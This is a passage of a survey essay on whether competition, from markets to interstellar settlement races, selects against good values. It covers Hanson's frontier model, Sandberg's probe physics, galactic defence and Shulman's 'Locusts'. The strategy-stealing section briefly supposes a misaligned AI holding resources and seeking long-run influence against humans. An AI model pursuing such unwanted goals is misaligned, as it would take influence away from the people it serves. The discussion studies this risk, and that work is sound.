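s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, so a more patient trader has a β closer to 1. The sum compares each possible event's true probability in a period, p, with the trader's estimate, q, and is zero if every estimate is correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

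Patience can therefore make up for mistakes. Suppose a fair coin decides which asset pays. A trader who knows that the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. A trader with a β of 0.99 who wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time has an index of −0.030, which is higher, so this trader ends up with the wealth. If the second trader believed 70% instead, the better-informed trader would win.

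The theorem assumes that traders live for ever, that the total supply of goods stays within fixed bounds, and that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. It also assumes that nobody steals, taxes or starts a war. These are strong assumptions for competition across interstellar space, where distance would make many trades impossible and there might be no court to enforce them. Blume and Easley show that the result can fail if markets are incomplete. Foolishly optimistic traders may then bid asset prices so high that sensible traders choose to save less and so lose out.

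Biological selection does not always favour patience either. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) derive that evolution should produce a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. In a growing population, a child born now is worth more than one born later because it starts having children sooner. Average growth over the 1.8 million years of human evolution must have been very close to zero, so the discount rate would be roughly the death rate, perhaps 2% a year. But if rare catastrophes sometimes killed much of the population at once, the discount rate could have reached about 5.5% a year even with almost no long-run growth. This may explain why people are as impatient as they are.

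The formula also fits a difference in patience between empty and crowded territory. Rapid growth in empty territory favours agents who want their returns soon. Once the territory is full, growth stops, and the only remaining reason for impatience is the risk of death, which would be small for minds that could keep backup copies. In the mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) therefore predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning cautious agents who reproduce without mixing their traits and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. He later found that settlers, too, would have infinite patience for investments whose returns kept pace with the wave of settlement.

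### Patient altruists and patient fanatics

The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a hopeful conclusion from this in a 2013 post, *Why might the future be good?* If people create the next generation and shape it according to their own values, those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. Selfish desires mostly concern the near term, so they should lose influence. Christiano expected the remaining values to be close to people's moral ideals, and only modestly worse than his own. On this view, altruism looks weak today partly because parents cannot pass on their values reliably, a handicap that better copying would remove.

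The obvious difficulty is that patience concerns when an agent wants things, and says nothing about what it wants. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, observes that religious fanatics, Nazis and Maoists have also cared strongly about the distant future. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is the share of the population that holds a set of values, f is the rate at which those values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. In his example, patient people with good values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A group of fanatics starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The good group's share rises to just over 20% and then declines. When it peaks, the fanatics already make up about half the population.

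The numbers are invented, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. He also thinks the altruists have advantages of their own, because their ideas have a wider appeal in peaceful times, they may reason better, and they are more willing to compromise. But fanaticism can spread quickly in a crisis, and fanatics have fewer scruples about seizing power. Crawford concludes that nobody should be confident about which side would win.

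Blume and Easley's formula supports his objection. It includes a trader's patience and the accuracy of the trader's beliefs, but not what the trader plans to do with the money, so an altruist and a tyrant who are equally patient and have the same beliefs have the same survival index. Christiano's argument is still a good reply to the claim that selection must favour selfishness, since it shows that altruists who plan ahead need not lose to people who want to enjoy themselves now. But it doesn't show that they have an advantage over anyone else who plans ahead.

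Money spent on good lives today counts as consumption, whatever the motive, so a patient altruist has to postpone most of the good. This is reasonable if the competition will end and leave time to spend the savings. If it never ends, a rival willing to wait a little longer will always grow faster than the altruist.

### Whether fast growers burn out

Some writers go further and argue that fast growth is self-defeating. The idea comes from discussions of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody seems to have arrived when a technological species should have had time to cross the galaxy. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes an early version by the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the limits of growth would act as a form of natural selection. He thought only civilisations that replaced material growth with other goals would survive, and that the galaxy would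 fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth eventually uses resources faster than nature supplies them, and that fast growers must then slow down or collapse, as the people of Easter Island may have done. They cite the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, as a society that does not grow exponentially. If extraterrestrial civilisations face the same limits, those that remain may have expanded too slowly to reach Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum acknowledge that the limit might lie well beyond a single planet, and that our failure to observe other civilisations cannot prove that sustained exponential growth is impossible.

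Wiley thinks the !Kung San are evidence for the opposite view. They did not spread across the Earth, whereas fast-expanding Western societies did, and world population now seems likely to level off without a collapse. Both sides are generalising from one planet. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) recounts that Haqq-Misra and Baum find the same fault in the Fermi paradox.

His stronger reply is that collapse would have to be nearly universal. If some civilisations avoid it, they can settle the rest of the galaxy. Collapse would also have to come before a civilisation spread to other stars, because afterwards a disaster in one system would be unlikely to bring down the others. Ships could not carry enough people between stars to spread overpopulation, and a ruined society might be unable to build ships. Easter Island's troubles did not spread to the rest of Polynesia. Each new settlement therefore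 improves the odds that some part of the civilisation survives.

Colin McInnes, a space engineer, calculated that if a population grows by 1% a year at constant density, the radius of its territory must grow by about a third of 1% a year. At a radius of 300 light-years, the edge would have to move outwards at the speed of light. Wiley finds that if ships can push the edge outwards at only a twentieth of that speed, the population starts to outgrow its territory at a radius of 15 light-years, a region with about 52 stars. But McInnes also describes a civilisation that lets its people multiply freely at the edge and holds numbers steady wherever resources run short. It never outgrows its supplies, and it could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

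A single civilisation of this kind would be enough to settle the galaxy, even if it expanded slowly. At a thousandth of the speed of light, its frontier would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 100 million years, about 1% of the age of the galaxy's disc. If lineages that grow recklessly do collapse, one that grows at a sustainable pace can settle the territory they leave behind.

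## Who would lead an uncoordinated settlement of space

Premise 3 is most likely to be true at the frontier of a wave of space settlement, because the territory ahead is always empty. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson worked out which settlers would lead such a wave. Much of the later debate is about whether his assumptions fit the physics of space travel.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

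Space in the model is almost empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which eventually uses its resources to launch new seeds towards oases further out. Breakdowns and collisions with dust destroy many of these seeds on the way.

Hanson assumes that the colonists' values differ or can mutate, and that each colony is free to act on its own. Nobody enforces property rights in unreached oases, so each one goes to whoever lands there first. He also assumes that the wave of colonists travels for a long time before it meets another civilisation's wave, and that technology has stopped improving because the settlers have already found most of what physics allows.

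Let x be the distance from one oasis to the next one that a lineage settles, and T the time between the two landings. The average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the colony's wealth when it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. A colony that waits longer has more wealth but loses time. Faster seeds save time, but they cost more and fewer of them survive. The settlers who lead the wave are those whose choices achieve

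the highest x/T for which G is at least 1.

A lineage with G below 1 dies out, but no lineage can keep G above 1 and stay in front. If the leading colonies had two surviving offspring each, one lineage could launch its seeds a little earlier or aim them a little farther, accept heavier losses, and still not die out. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until no lineage has surplus offspring left to trade for speed. At a stable frontier, each colony therefore has one surviving offspring on average, however many seeds it launches, and deaths between the oases cancel out growth at the oases.

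Hanson finds that selection at the front of the wave favors speed of travel, and that reproduction matters there only as a means to that speed. Lineages that stay at the front only replace themselves, while those that fall behind increase in number, so the leaders are not the settlers who multiply fastest.

### What a comfortable life costs in speed

A simple case shows how much speed a lineage loses by spending on good lives. Suppose that a colony's wealth grows at a constant rate g, that seeds die at a constant rate m per light-year, and that they fly at speed v. A colony that starts with enough wealth for one seed can build e^(gs) seeds after s years, and a fraction e^(−mx) of them survive a flight of x light-years. Exactly one survives if gs = mx, so the colony has to stay for mx/g years. The flight takes another x/v years. Dividing the distance by the total time gives the speed of the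 frontier:

w = 1 / (m/g + 1/v)

Hanson's more general formula reduces to this when both rates are constant. The following numbers are illustrative, not his. If wealth grows at 5% a year, and seeds fly at half the speed of light (0.5c) and die at a rate of 0.1 per light-year, each light-year takes two years of growth and two years of flight, so the frontier moves at 0.25c. If settlers consume so much that their wealth grows at only 2.5% a year, each light-year takes four years of growth and two of flight, so their frontier moves at only 0.167c.

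Giving up much less growth also leaves a lineage behind in the long run. A lineage that gives up 1% of its growth moves at 0.2487c. It falls ten light-years behind after about 8,000 years and reaches the far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across about 2,000 years too late.

The penalty depends heavily on how dangerous the journey is:

| Death rate per light-year | Speed with 5% growth | Speed with 2.5% growth | Speed lost |
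|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250c | 0.167c | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.455c | 0.417c | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.495c | 0.490c | 1% |

If seeds rarely die, a colony can replace its losses after a short stay, and the wave moves almost as fast as the ships. Selection against comfort is then much weaker.

### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson finds that toughness is extremely valuable where travel is dangerous. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the death rate lets one in a million survive, and halving it again lets one in a thousand survive. Settlers would therefore trade a trillion ordinary seeds for a thousand of the toughest.

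He also finds that a colony launches its seeds only when its own growth starts to slow, because until then it gains more by staying. If our descendants already had the preferences that the race selects for, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slowed here.

In Hanson's model, the leading settlers use only part of the "cosmic commons" of his title, the unclaimed matter and energy of the reachable universe. They ignore any resource that supports only slow growth, so they probably skip huge projects such as collecting most of a star's light. Hanson compares the wave of settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

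A slower wave, with different values, could follow and use the resources left behind. Hanson calculates that if it moves at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it will at any given time have covered less than half the volume the first has, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. The comfortable settlers in the example, at two-thirds of the leaders' speed, would have covered 30%. Within a single galaxy, though, they would eventually cover the same volume, reaching the far side only 200,000 years after the leaders. Hanson says that leaving out these slower waves may be the most serious gap in his analysis. The gap is very important here because the slower settlers might still end up with most of the matter.

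Hanson offered the model partly to explain why the sky looks untouched. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that matter around each one intercepts less than 1% of its light. In his model, a wave could have passed through long ago and left the solar system alone. If so, astronomers should eventually see a wall of activity at some distance, debris nearby, and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth. But the sky would also look untouched if no wave had ever started, so its appearance is little support for the model.

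### Those who fall behind and those who stay

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) used the same model to describe the lives of our descendants in a million years. He offered the description as a baseline, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants.

According to the chapter, coordination would have to begin before enough settlers with different values are so far away and moving so fast that nobody behind them can reward or punish them. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later ships will be richer and more advanced than earlier ones and can overtake a colony that breaks the rules, but this threat fades as growth slows.

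In this scenario, frontier colonists spend little on luxuries. They exploit each oasis as fast as they can and do not care what happens to it after the seeds have gone. Hanson compares their lives to those of wild plants and animals, or of people living at subsistence level, and again thinks they could be happy.

Most lineages eventually fall behind the front through bad luck. By the time they arrive, others have taken the best oases, so they stay longer at poorer ones and invest more in fighting and in looking for free sites. They also take large risks, since only an unlikely success can return them to the lead. Hanson suggests that an intense race might favour groups of colonies that avoid targeting the same oases and cooperate to keep outsiders away.

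The colonists who stop racing may matter most, because nearly all settled space will eventually lie far behind the frontier. Hanson's 2008 chapter is less bleak about this region than his 1998 paper. A leading lineage can occasionally leave a few colonists behind and still keep its place for a long time, so selection works only weakly against doing so. Those colonists could develop their oasis and then send seeds to the empty ones around it, soon filling a region that had looked burnt out. Hanson assumes that they could hold what they had settled, so the region's character would depend for a long time on which colonists the racers happened to leave there. He concludes that the way of life of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary".

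Even if selection determines who leads the wave of settlement, it may not determine what most of the settled universe is like. Those who stay behind would descend from racers and might share many of their values, but the model does not imply that they would live like racers.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related doubt on a mailing list in March 1998. Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, so that each region would concentrate its resources there and leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

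### How many generations physics allows

Selection needs many generations, and Hanson gets them by assuming short journeys. If each journey covers ten light-years, a lineage needs 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, which is plenty for small differences in speed to matter.

The futurist Anders Sandberg starts from a different plan in *Space races* (2018). He and Stuart Armstrong had earlier argued that a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send a self-copying probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then send copies to the stars of its galaxy. This would take only two generations if the probes did not stop on the way. Selection could do very little in that time, so the values of whoever launched the first probes would spread almost unchanged, whether or not they were good.

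Which of these pictures is right depends on the death rate of seeds. At 0.1 per light-year, as in the first row of the table, a colony would have to launch about 22,000 seeds for one to survive a jump of 100 light-years. For a jump of 1,000 light-years it would need about 10^43, so seeds would have to stop often. But if the rate were one per 100,000 light-years, fewer than three seeds would be enough for one to cross the whole galaxy.

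Sandberg also finds that the resources needed for a journey stay modest up to some distance or speed, then grow without limit. That threshold depends on the probe's design and the dust in its path. He calculates that the risk of hitting an object a metre or more across is tiny. Fine dust is a greater danger, but he thinks shielding could probably protect against it at moderate speeds. If so, long jumps are feasible and Hanson's thousands of generations are unnecessary. Sandberg admits that the amount of larger dust is uncertain, and that a good estimate would need a fairly specific model of the probe.

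Using resources for comfort matters less between galaxies, because ships are in flight nearly all the time. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) therefore takes the speed of expansion to be close to the speed of the ships. Suppose two lineages fly at the same speed and stop every two million light-years. One needs 40 years at each stop, which is Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of how long settlers take to put a new system's resources to use. The other lives more comfortably and needs 80. After a billion light-years and 500 stops, the second lineage is only 20,000 years behind. By the time it arrives, the first can have spread at most 20,000 light-years from its landing site, so the second could still claim much of the rest of the galaxy.

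The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can travel. Even at the speed of light, a probe could never reach galaxies now more than about 15 billion light-years away. A probe launched at 0.5c that then coasts can reach only those within about 4 billion light-years, because the expansion gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports that if it stops every billion years to refuel and accelerate, it can reach about 7.5 billion light-years. This range covers more than six times the volume. The longest trips would need dozens of stops, still far fewer than the thousands of generations in Hanson's scenario.

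The race would also eventually end. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković describe in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) how the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies that gravity does not bind to one another, making each an "island universe". Our own Local Group, which includes Andromeda, will be entirely separate in about 100 billion years. After that, lineages in different groups will be unable to invade or outrun one another. A patient lineage that had postponed good lives in order to compete could then start using its saved resources for them, although it might still have competitors within its own group.

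Long before then, distance would make a common policy hard to maintain. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the Milky Way could only ever exchange messages with a settlement beyond the Local Group at most about 2,770 times, and far fewer times with most. The paper also points out that expansion can continue even if settlers' goals change, as long as each newly settled galaxy has some reason to settle the next. So a civilisation that kept spreading for billions of years would not show that selection had made its members alike, or that they had come to value spreading for its own sake.

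### How much a race would burn

Even if a race to settle space did little to change anyone's values, it could still waste most of the resources the racers were competing for. This would be negative-sum competition, since every racer would prefer an agreement to go more slowly and keep the fuel they would otherwise burn.

*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uncoordinated settlement would waste an enormous amount of resources, perhaps most of those within reach. It considers probes that carry whole societies and gather matter as they fly. The fastest probes reach new matter first, but they have to accelerate it to their own speed before using it. To do this, they throw other matter backwards as rocket exhaust, which makes that matter harder for latecomers to use.

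Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the kinetic energy and saves about 9 million years on a journey of a billion light-years. A reader objected that this extra speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain. The saving is less than 1% of the travel time, but it is long enough to settle an entire galaxy before a rival arrives, so racers would have good reason to use the extra energy. The total waste depends on how much fuel they use compared with everything they could win.

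Sandberg's model gives an estimate. A group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. If conversion is perfect and all the probes fly at the same speed, that speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

A group must divide its resources between building probes and the energy to move them, so it can send probes faster if it builds fewer. Sandberg considers a group that wants to reach every part of the accessible universe at the same time, with the most distant probes flying at close to the speed of light. That group should put about 27% of its resources into probes and the rest into energy. If all the probes flew at the same speed instead, the same split would send them at 0.96c.

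Sandberg calculates that one solar system's worth of mass and energy could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 0.87c to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. He also considers probes so fast that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would begin to produce new particles as it hit them. Launching these would take about 100 million times as much energy, or at most about 100 million solar systems' worth. He concludes that the fuel needed for a fast expansion is very small compared with the space it opens up.

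His racers also gain by investing before they launch their fastest probes. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 0.83c to a target 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can manage only 0.55c, but if it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The example assumes the group can use the new resources immediately. A delay of 40 years would cancel the advantage over 200 light-years, but would hardly matter over millions of light-years. The richer group could also win by copying the plan.

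Waiting for better technology can also be worthwhile. Over a billion light-years, a probe makes up for a one-year delay if it travels faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. This is reassuring for anyone who wants time to think before launching, unless a rival uses that time to stop them from launching.

Sandberg allows two exceptions to his conclusion. Racers might need huge numbers of probes because nearly all of them are lost on the way, as happens at Hanson's frontier. Rivals who have all reached the maximum speed might also launch extra probes to improve their chances of landing first.

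The second exception may be more common than it sounds, since we would expect mature civilisations to have equal technology and face the same speed limit. In economists' standard model of such contests, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals together spend half of what the prize is worth, and ten spend 90%. If every star system were the prize in such a contest, and the colonies had the resources to spend that much, Hanson would be right about the waste even though reaching high speed itself takes few resources. A limit on the number of useful probes, or an agreement to divide the targets, would prevent this waste.

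Sandberg also thinks that uncoordinated settlement could do harm. He argues that resources are most valuable if used in the very far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that moving matter against the expansion of the universe to collect it in one place would use up 65% of the mass within reach, or over 92% if settlers had spread at the speed of light. Even a perfectly united civilisation would use up some of this mass if it wanted all its matter in one place.

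### Whether attackers could take what others have settled

Both Hanson and Sandberg assume that whoever settles a place first can keep it. If attackers could seize developed systems with few resources, settlers would have to keep building weapons after all the empty territory was taken, and selection would favour those who fought best.

Hanson argues that interstellar travel takes so many resources that an invader would use up more than it could gain, even against a moderately developed oasis. He adds that weapons that destroy an oasis from a distance might require few resources. Sandberg points out that defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader could use them. Both arguments apply to attackers who want resources, but they give little reason to think an oasis would be safe from someone who only wants to eliminate a rival.

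The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case for defence. Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two civilisations, one controlling all of the Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have reached the limits of technology, and neither can travel faster than light.

The attacker's lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Millidge estimates that a whole galaxy firing together could focus 10^35 watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. That would tear the Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Millidge says ten microseconds, but his own figures give the longer time.) Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but habitats that change course at random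 could be almost anywhere by then.

Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. If the defenders saw the launch of a projectile travelling at 0.9c, they would have more than 250,000 years' warning and would only need to push it slightly off course. Even at 0.99c, the warning could be about 25,000 years. The attacker could try to hide the launch, but Millidge thinks defenders with sensors spread far outside their galaxy would probably detect it. Invasion ships are at a greater disadvantage because they must slow down on arrival. They have to carry fuel for this, and their exhaust would make them visible for thousands of years.

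Millidge concludes that a prepared galaxy would be extremely hard to conquer. An attacker would lose more in a war than it could gain, and the universe would end up divided among the first settlers of each galaxy. But staying prepared would constrain how people lived, even if nobody ever attacked. The defenders would have to give up large fixed structures around stars and scatter their people and machines among billions of moving habitats. This would waste energy, slow down communication, and rule out the dense centres where the most powerful minds could think fastest.

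Millidge acknowledges that attackers and defenders are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars. A laser fired across four light-years is aimed using information that will be only eight years out of date when the beam arrives, and a projectile at 0.99c would give about 15 days' warning. He still expects defenders to have a small advantage. But Hanson's colonies compete over these shorter distances, for one star after another, so the argument about galaxies only weakly supports Hanson's assumption that colonists can hold a single oasis.

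Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presents Millidge's analysis with more confidence. He says that few of the universe's resources will probably go to waste, and that a "cosmic land grab" lasting a few million years will decide who owns what almost permanently. A few million years would be enough to settle our galaxy and its close neighbours, but galaxies billions of light-years away would take billions of years. Strong defence also does not prevent waste during the land grab.

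Other writers expect settled space to be violent. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus, from evolutionary biology and the theory of international relations, that spreading into space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian" picture largely flawed, although it agrees that any plan for settling space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. (Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common power over them live in a state of war.)

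Carlsmith is wary of confidence on either side. He worries most about agents he calls "locusts", which value expanding and consuming resources for their own sake. In his talk, he said that people often tell him they are sure defence wins in space, and that their certainty surprises him. If they are wrong, other civilisations might have to build ever larger arsenals against the locusts. They could not negotiate an end to the arms race, because locusts would enjoy building weapons.

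A reader of the talk's transcript thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 20% figure follows if attackers would ruin everything where defence lacks the advantage and locusts would do no damage where it has it. Known physics makes 80% a reasonable guess for war between distant galaxies, but it seems high for neighbouring stars, and future weapons may not resemble lasers and projectiles. One possibility raised in the replies is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which might let someone with few resources destroy everything.

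The 20% estimate also leaves out the race to settle space. If locusts reached most galaxies first, a strong defence would help them keep what they had taken.

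## Whether agents with good values can use the same strategies

Locusts would reach most galaxies first only if their values made them faster. Premise 2 is that values can do this, and Hanson's model of the frontier seems to support it, since settlers who consumed more moved more slowly. But those settlers did their extra consuming while the race was still going on. If they had raced as hard as everyone else and waited until afterwards to live well, they might have lost nothing.

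### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made this argument in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring advanced civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the lives they produce along the way contain much less happiness, or more misery than happiness. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent the loss. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

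Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could travel at close to top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start producing welfare. A self-copying probe needs fuel, engines, factories, an artificial intelligence to run them, and a library of star charts and technology that might fill many billions of gigabytes. Instructions to create happy lives later might make that library a billionth larger. The instructions could specify what to create, or just tell the probe to obey orders that would follow behind the frontier.

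The library is itself a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days at close to the speed of light. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would cause much bigger differences.

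A penalty this small matters only if the race is long enough. The table shows how far the slower civilisation expands away from its rival before the faster one overtakes and surrounds it. The figures assume that probes fly straight at constant speed and can pass through the other side's territory. If the faster side had to go around, the slower side would get further.

| Speed penalty | Homes 10 light-years apart | Homes 1 million light-years apart |
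|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | 100 million light-years |
| One in a million | 10 million light-years | 1 trillion light-years |
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years | 10^18 light-years |

Shulman acknowledges that in an infinite universe full of unclaimed matter, any penalty would eventually be fatal. In ours, nobody can reach galaxies more than about 15 billion light-years away, so a penalty of one in a trillion would never be fatal to the Eudaimonians. But if neighbours are ten light-years apart, the Eudaimonians could survive a penalty of at most about one part in 1.5 billion, and a penalty of 1% would confine them to a small part of a single galaxy. So it matters a lot whether Shulman's figure of one in a trillion is roughly right.

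That figure covers only the burden of carrying the instructions. Locusts might also gain speed by burning things that Eudaimonians would rather keep. Shulman imagines Locusts who have fallen behind taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice on how to go a trillionth faster. He replies that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources early on, for as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. As the universe filled up, extra speed would win fewer new galaxies, so they would cut back well before the end and leave the last galaxies intact. Most of the resources are in those late galaxies, since seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius.

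This seems right about the end of the race. In the middle, the Locusts would still burn more than the Eudaimonians could justify, and the result depends on how much speed the extra burning adds. Sandberg found that a fast expansion takes little fuel, which suggests that it would add very little. But it could add a lot if nearly all seeds die on the way, as at Hanson's frontier.

Hanson replied to the post, agreeing that a group that controlled much of the early frontier could end up with much of what remained unburnt. The group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its oases only once they were too far behind the frontier to matter. But he said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience, which is a good answer if the programming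 lasts.

Another commenter doubted that it would, because a mutant probe that dropped the instructions and did a little better might take over the frontier from within. Shulman thinks error-correcting copies would make such mutations extremely rare. The commenter also pointed out that the plan assumes settlers can defend what they have taken, since otherwise the time for good lives would never come. Shulman granted that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years to compute with less energy in a colder universe. But interstellar distances are large, and settlers who expected an attack could use up their resources quickly and still get some good out of them.

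The same commenter asked why anyone would pay to launch probes that made strangers happy. Shulman thought the Locusts would have more trouble raising money, because a project to fill the universe with replicators "isn't exactly exciting to rally around", whereas backers of probes with a further purpose could be promised defence, information and perhaps some resources in return. The commenter conceded that they had probably been too pessimistic.

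### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with goals that nobody wanted controls 1%. He assumes that for every strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with the same resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. If the assumption holds, the humans can form 99 groups that each do as well as the AI, and together they should end up with 99% of the future.

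Agents with good values can easily copy many strategies. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that does not, and pay the profits into a different account. Other strategies depend on how common the agent's values are. For example, someone might get ahead by dealing mainly with people who share their values, but a group with different values can copy this only if its values are at least as common.

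The argument from symmetry comes from *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (Taylor 2017), which studies games where players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose good agents make up 75% of the players and a hostile coalition makes up the other 25%. The good agents split into three groups, each as large as the hostile one, and each group independently chooses its moves the way the hostile coalition does. The rules treat the four groups alike, so each can expect a quarter of the prize, and the good agents can expect three-quarters in total. They can count on somewhat less than their share of the players when they don't divide evenly into groups of the hostile coalition's size. For example, a coalition of 70% facing one of 30% can form only two such groups, so it can count on an average of two-thirds of the prize.

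Copying the majority's strategy isn't guaranteed to protect a minority. In one of Taylor's games, every player picks an option, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. If the majority secretly agrees on a random option, everyone else has to guess which one. Copying is therefore guaranteed to protect good values only if their holders start with at least half of the resources, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

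The theorem also assumes that the majority knows the minority's strategy. That strategy may be hard to find out, and one that works in one place may not work in another. A plan to mine the nearest asteroid is no use to settlers who have no asteroids, so they would have to copy their rival's method of choosing a plan. Taylor leaves open how anyone could do that.

Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, thought people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that they would have help from an AI that knew as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because they mistakenly thought it was a good idea. This would be worse than dropping out of the competition, since it would strengthen the other side.

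Another reader gave the example of a gunfight in which the slower cowboy decides to copy his opponent's strategy of firing first, but has already been shot. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the assumption, which requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start. But it does show that having the same strategies available doesn't always protect an agent. If a small group could destroy a much larger one with a surprise attack, a rival with less than 1% of the world's resources could end up with all of them.

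### Rivals who want to keep the resources and rivals who want to burn them

Premise 2 is about values, which are easy to confuse with labour. In Carlsmith's example, parents who hire a security guard to protect their children use someone else's labour to pursue their own values. He expects human workers to become hopelessly uncompetitive once machines can do nearly everything better, but this would not by itself make human values uncompetitive, because the machines could work for people who hold those values.

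In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. The first is negative-sum competition, like that between Alexander's fish farmers. Competitors could avoid it by foreseeing the losses and committing to prevent them. Carlsmith admits that this is hard, but nobody wants the waste, and he hopes that better technology will make commitments easier to trust. The second problem is that the strategy-stealing assumption may be false, so that good values lose even when nothing is wasted by mistake.

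A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that wants only to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. It doesn't care about anyone's welfare, but until it starts making paperclips, it wants the same things as a utilitarian who plans to fill the universe with happiness. Suppose that each can win 100 galaxies, but an all-out race would force each to burn 60 of them. If they agreed to slow down, each would burn only 10 and have 90 left to use instead of 40. Both would gain, so they have good reason to make the agreement if each can check that the other keeps it.

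A locust would refuse, because burning the 60 galaxies is its goal. Carlsmith compares dealing with one to cooperating with a program that always defects, or with a leopard. A locust might still agree to a border if war would slow its expansion, but that would not save the galaxies on its side. And if burning a galaxy made it 1% faster (Carlsmith's illustrative figure), its neighbours would have to burn theirs too or lose the race.

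Carlsmith and Shulman therefore disagree more about physics than about values. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1% advantage puts the locust 100 million light-years ahead, while Shulman's figure of one trillionth puts it a hundredth of a light-year ahead. Carlsmith says he is no expert on space settlement and does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

### Other disadvantages of good values

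Locusts are Carlsmith's hardest case, but he lists several other ways in which good values could be a handicap. For example, some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when it would help them achieve their goals, while a paperclip maximiser has no such moral constraints. The size of this handicap depends on how often lying, cheating or stealing would help.

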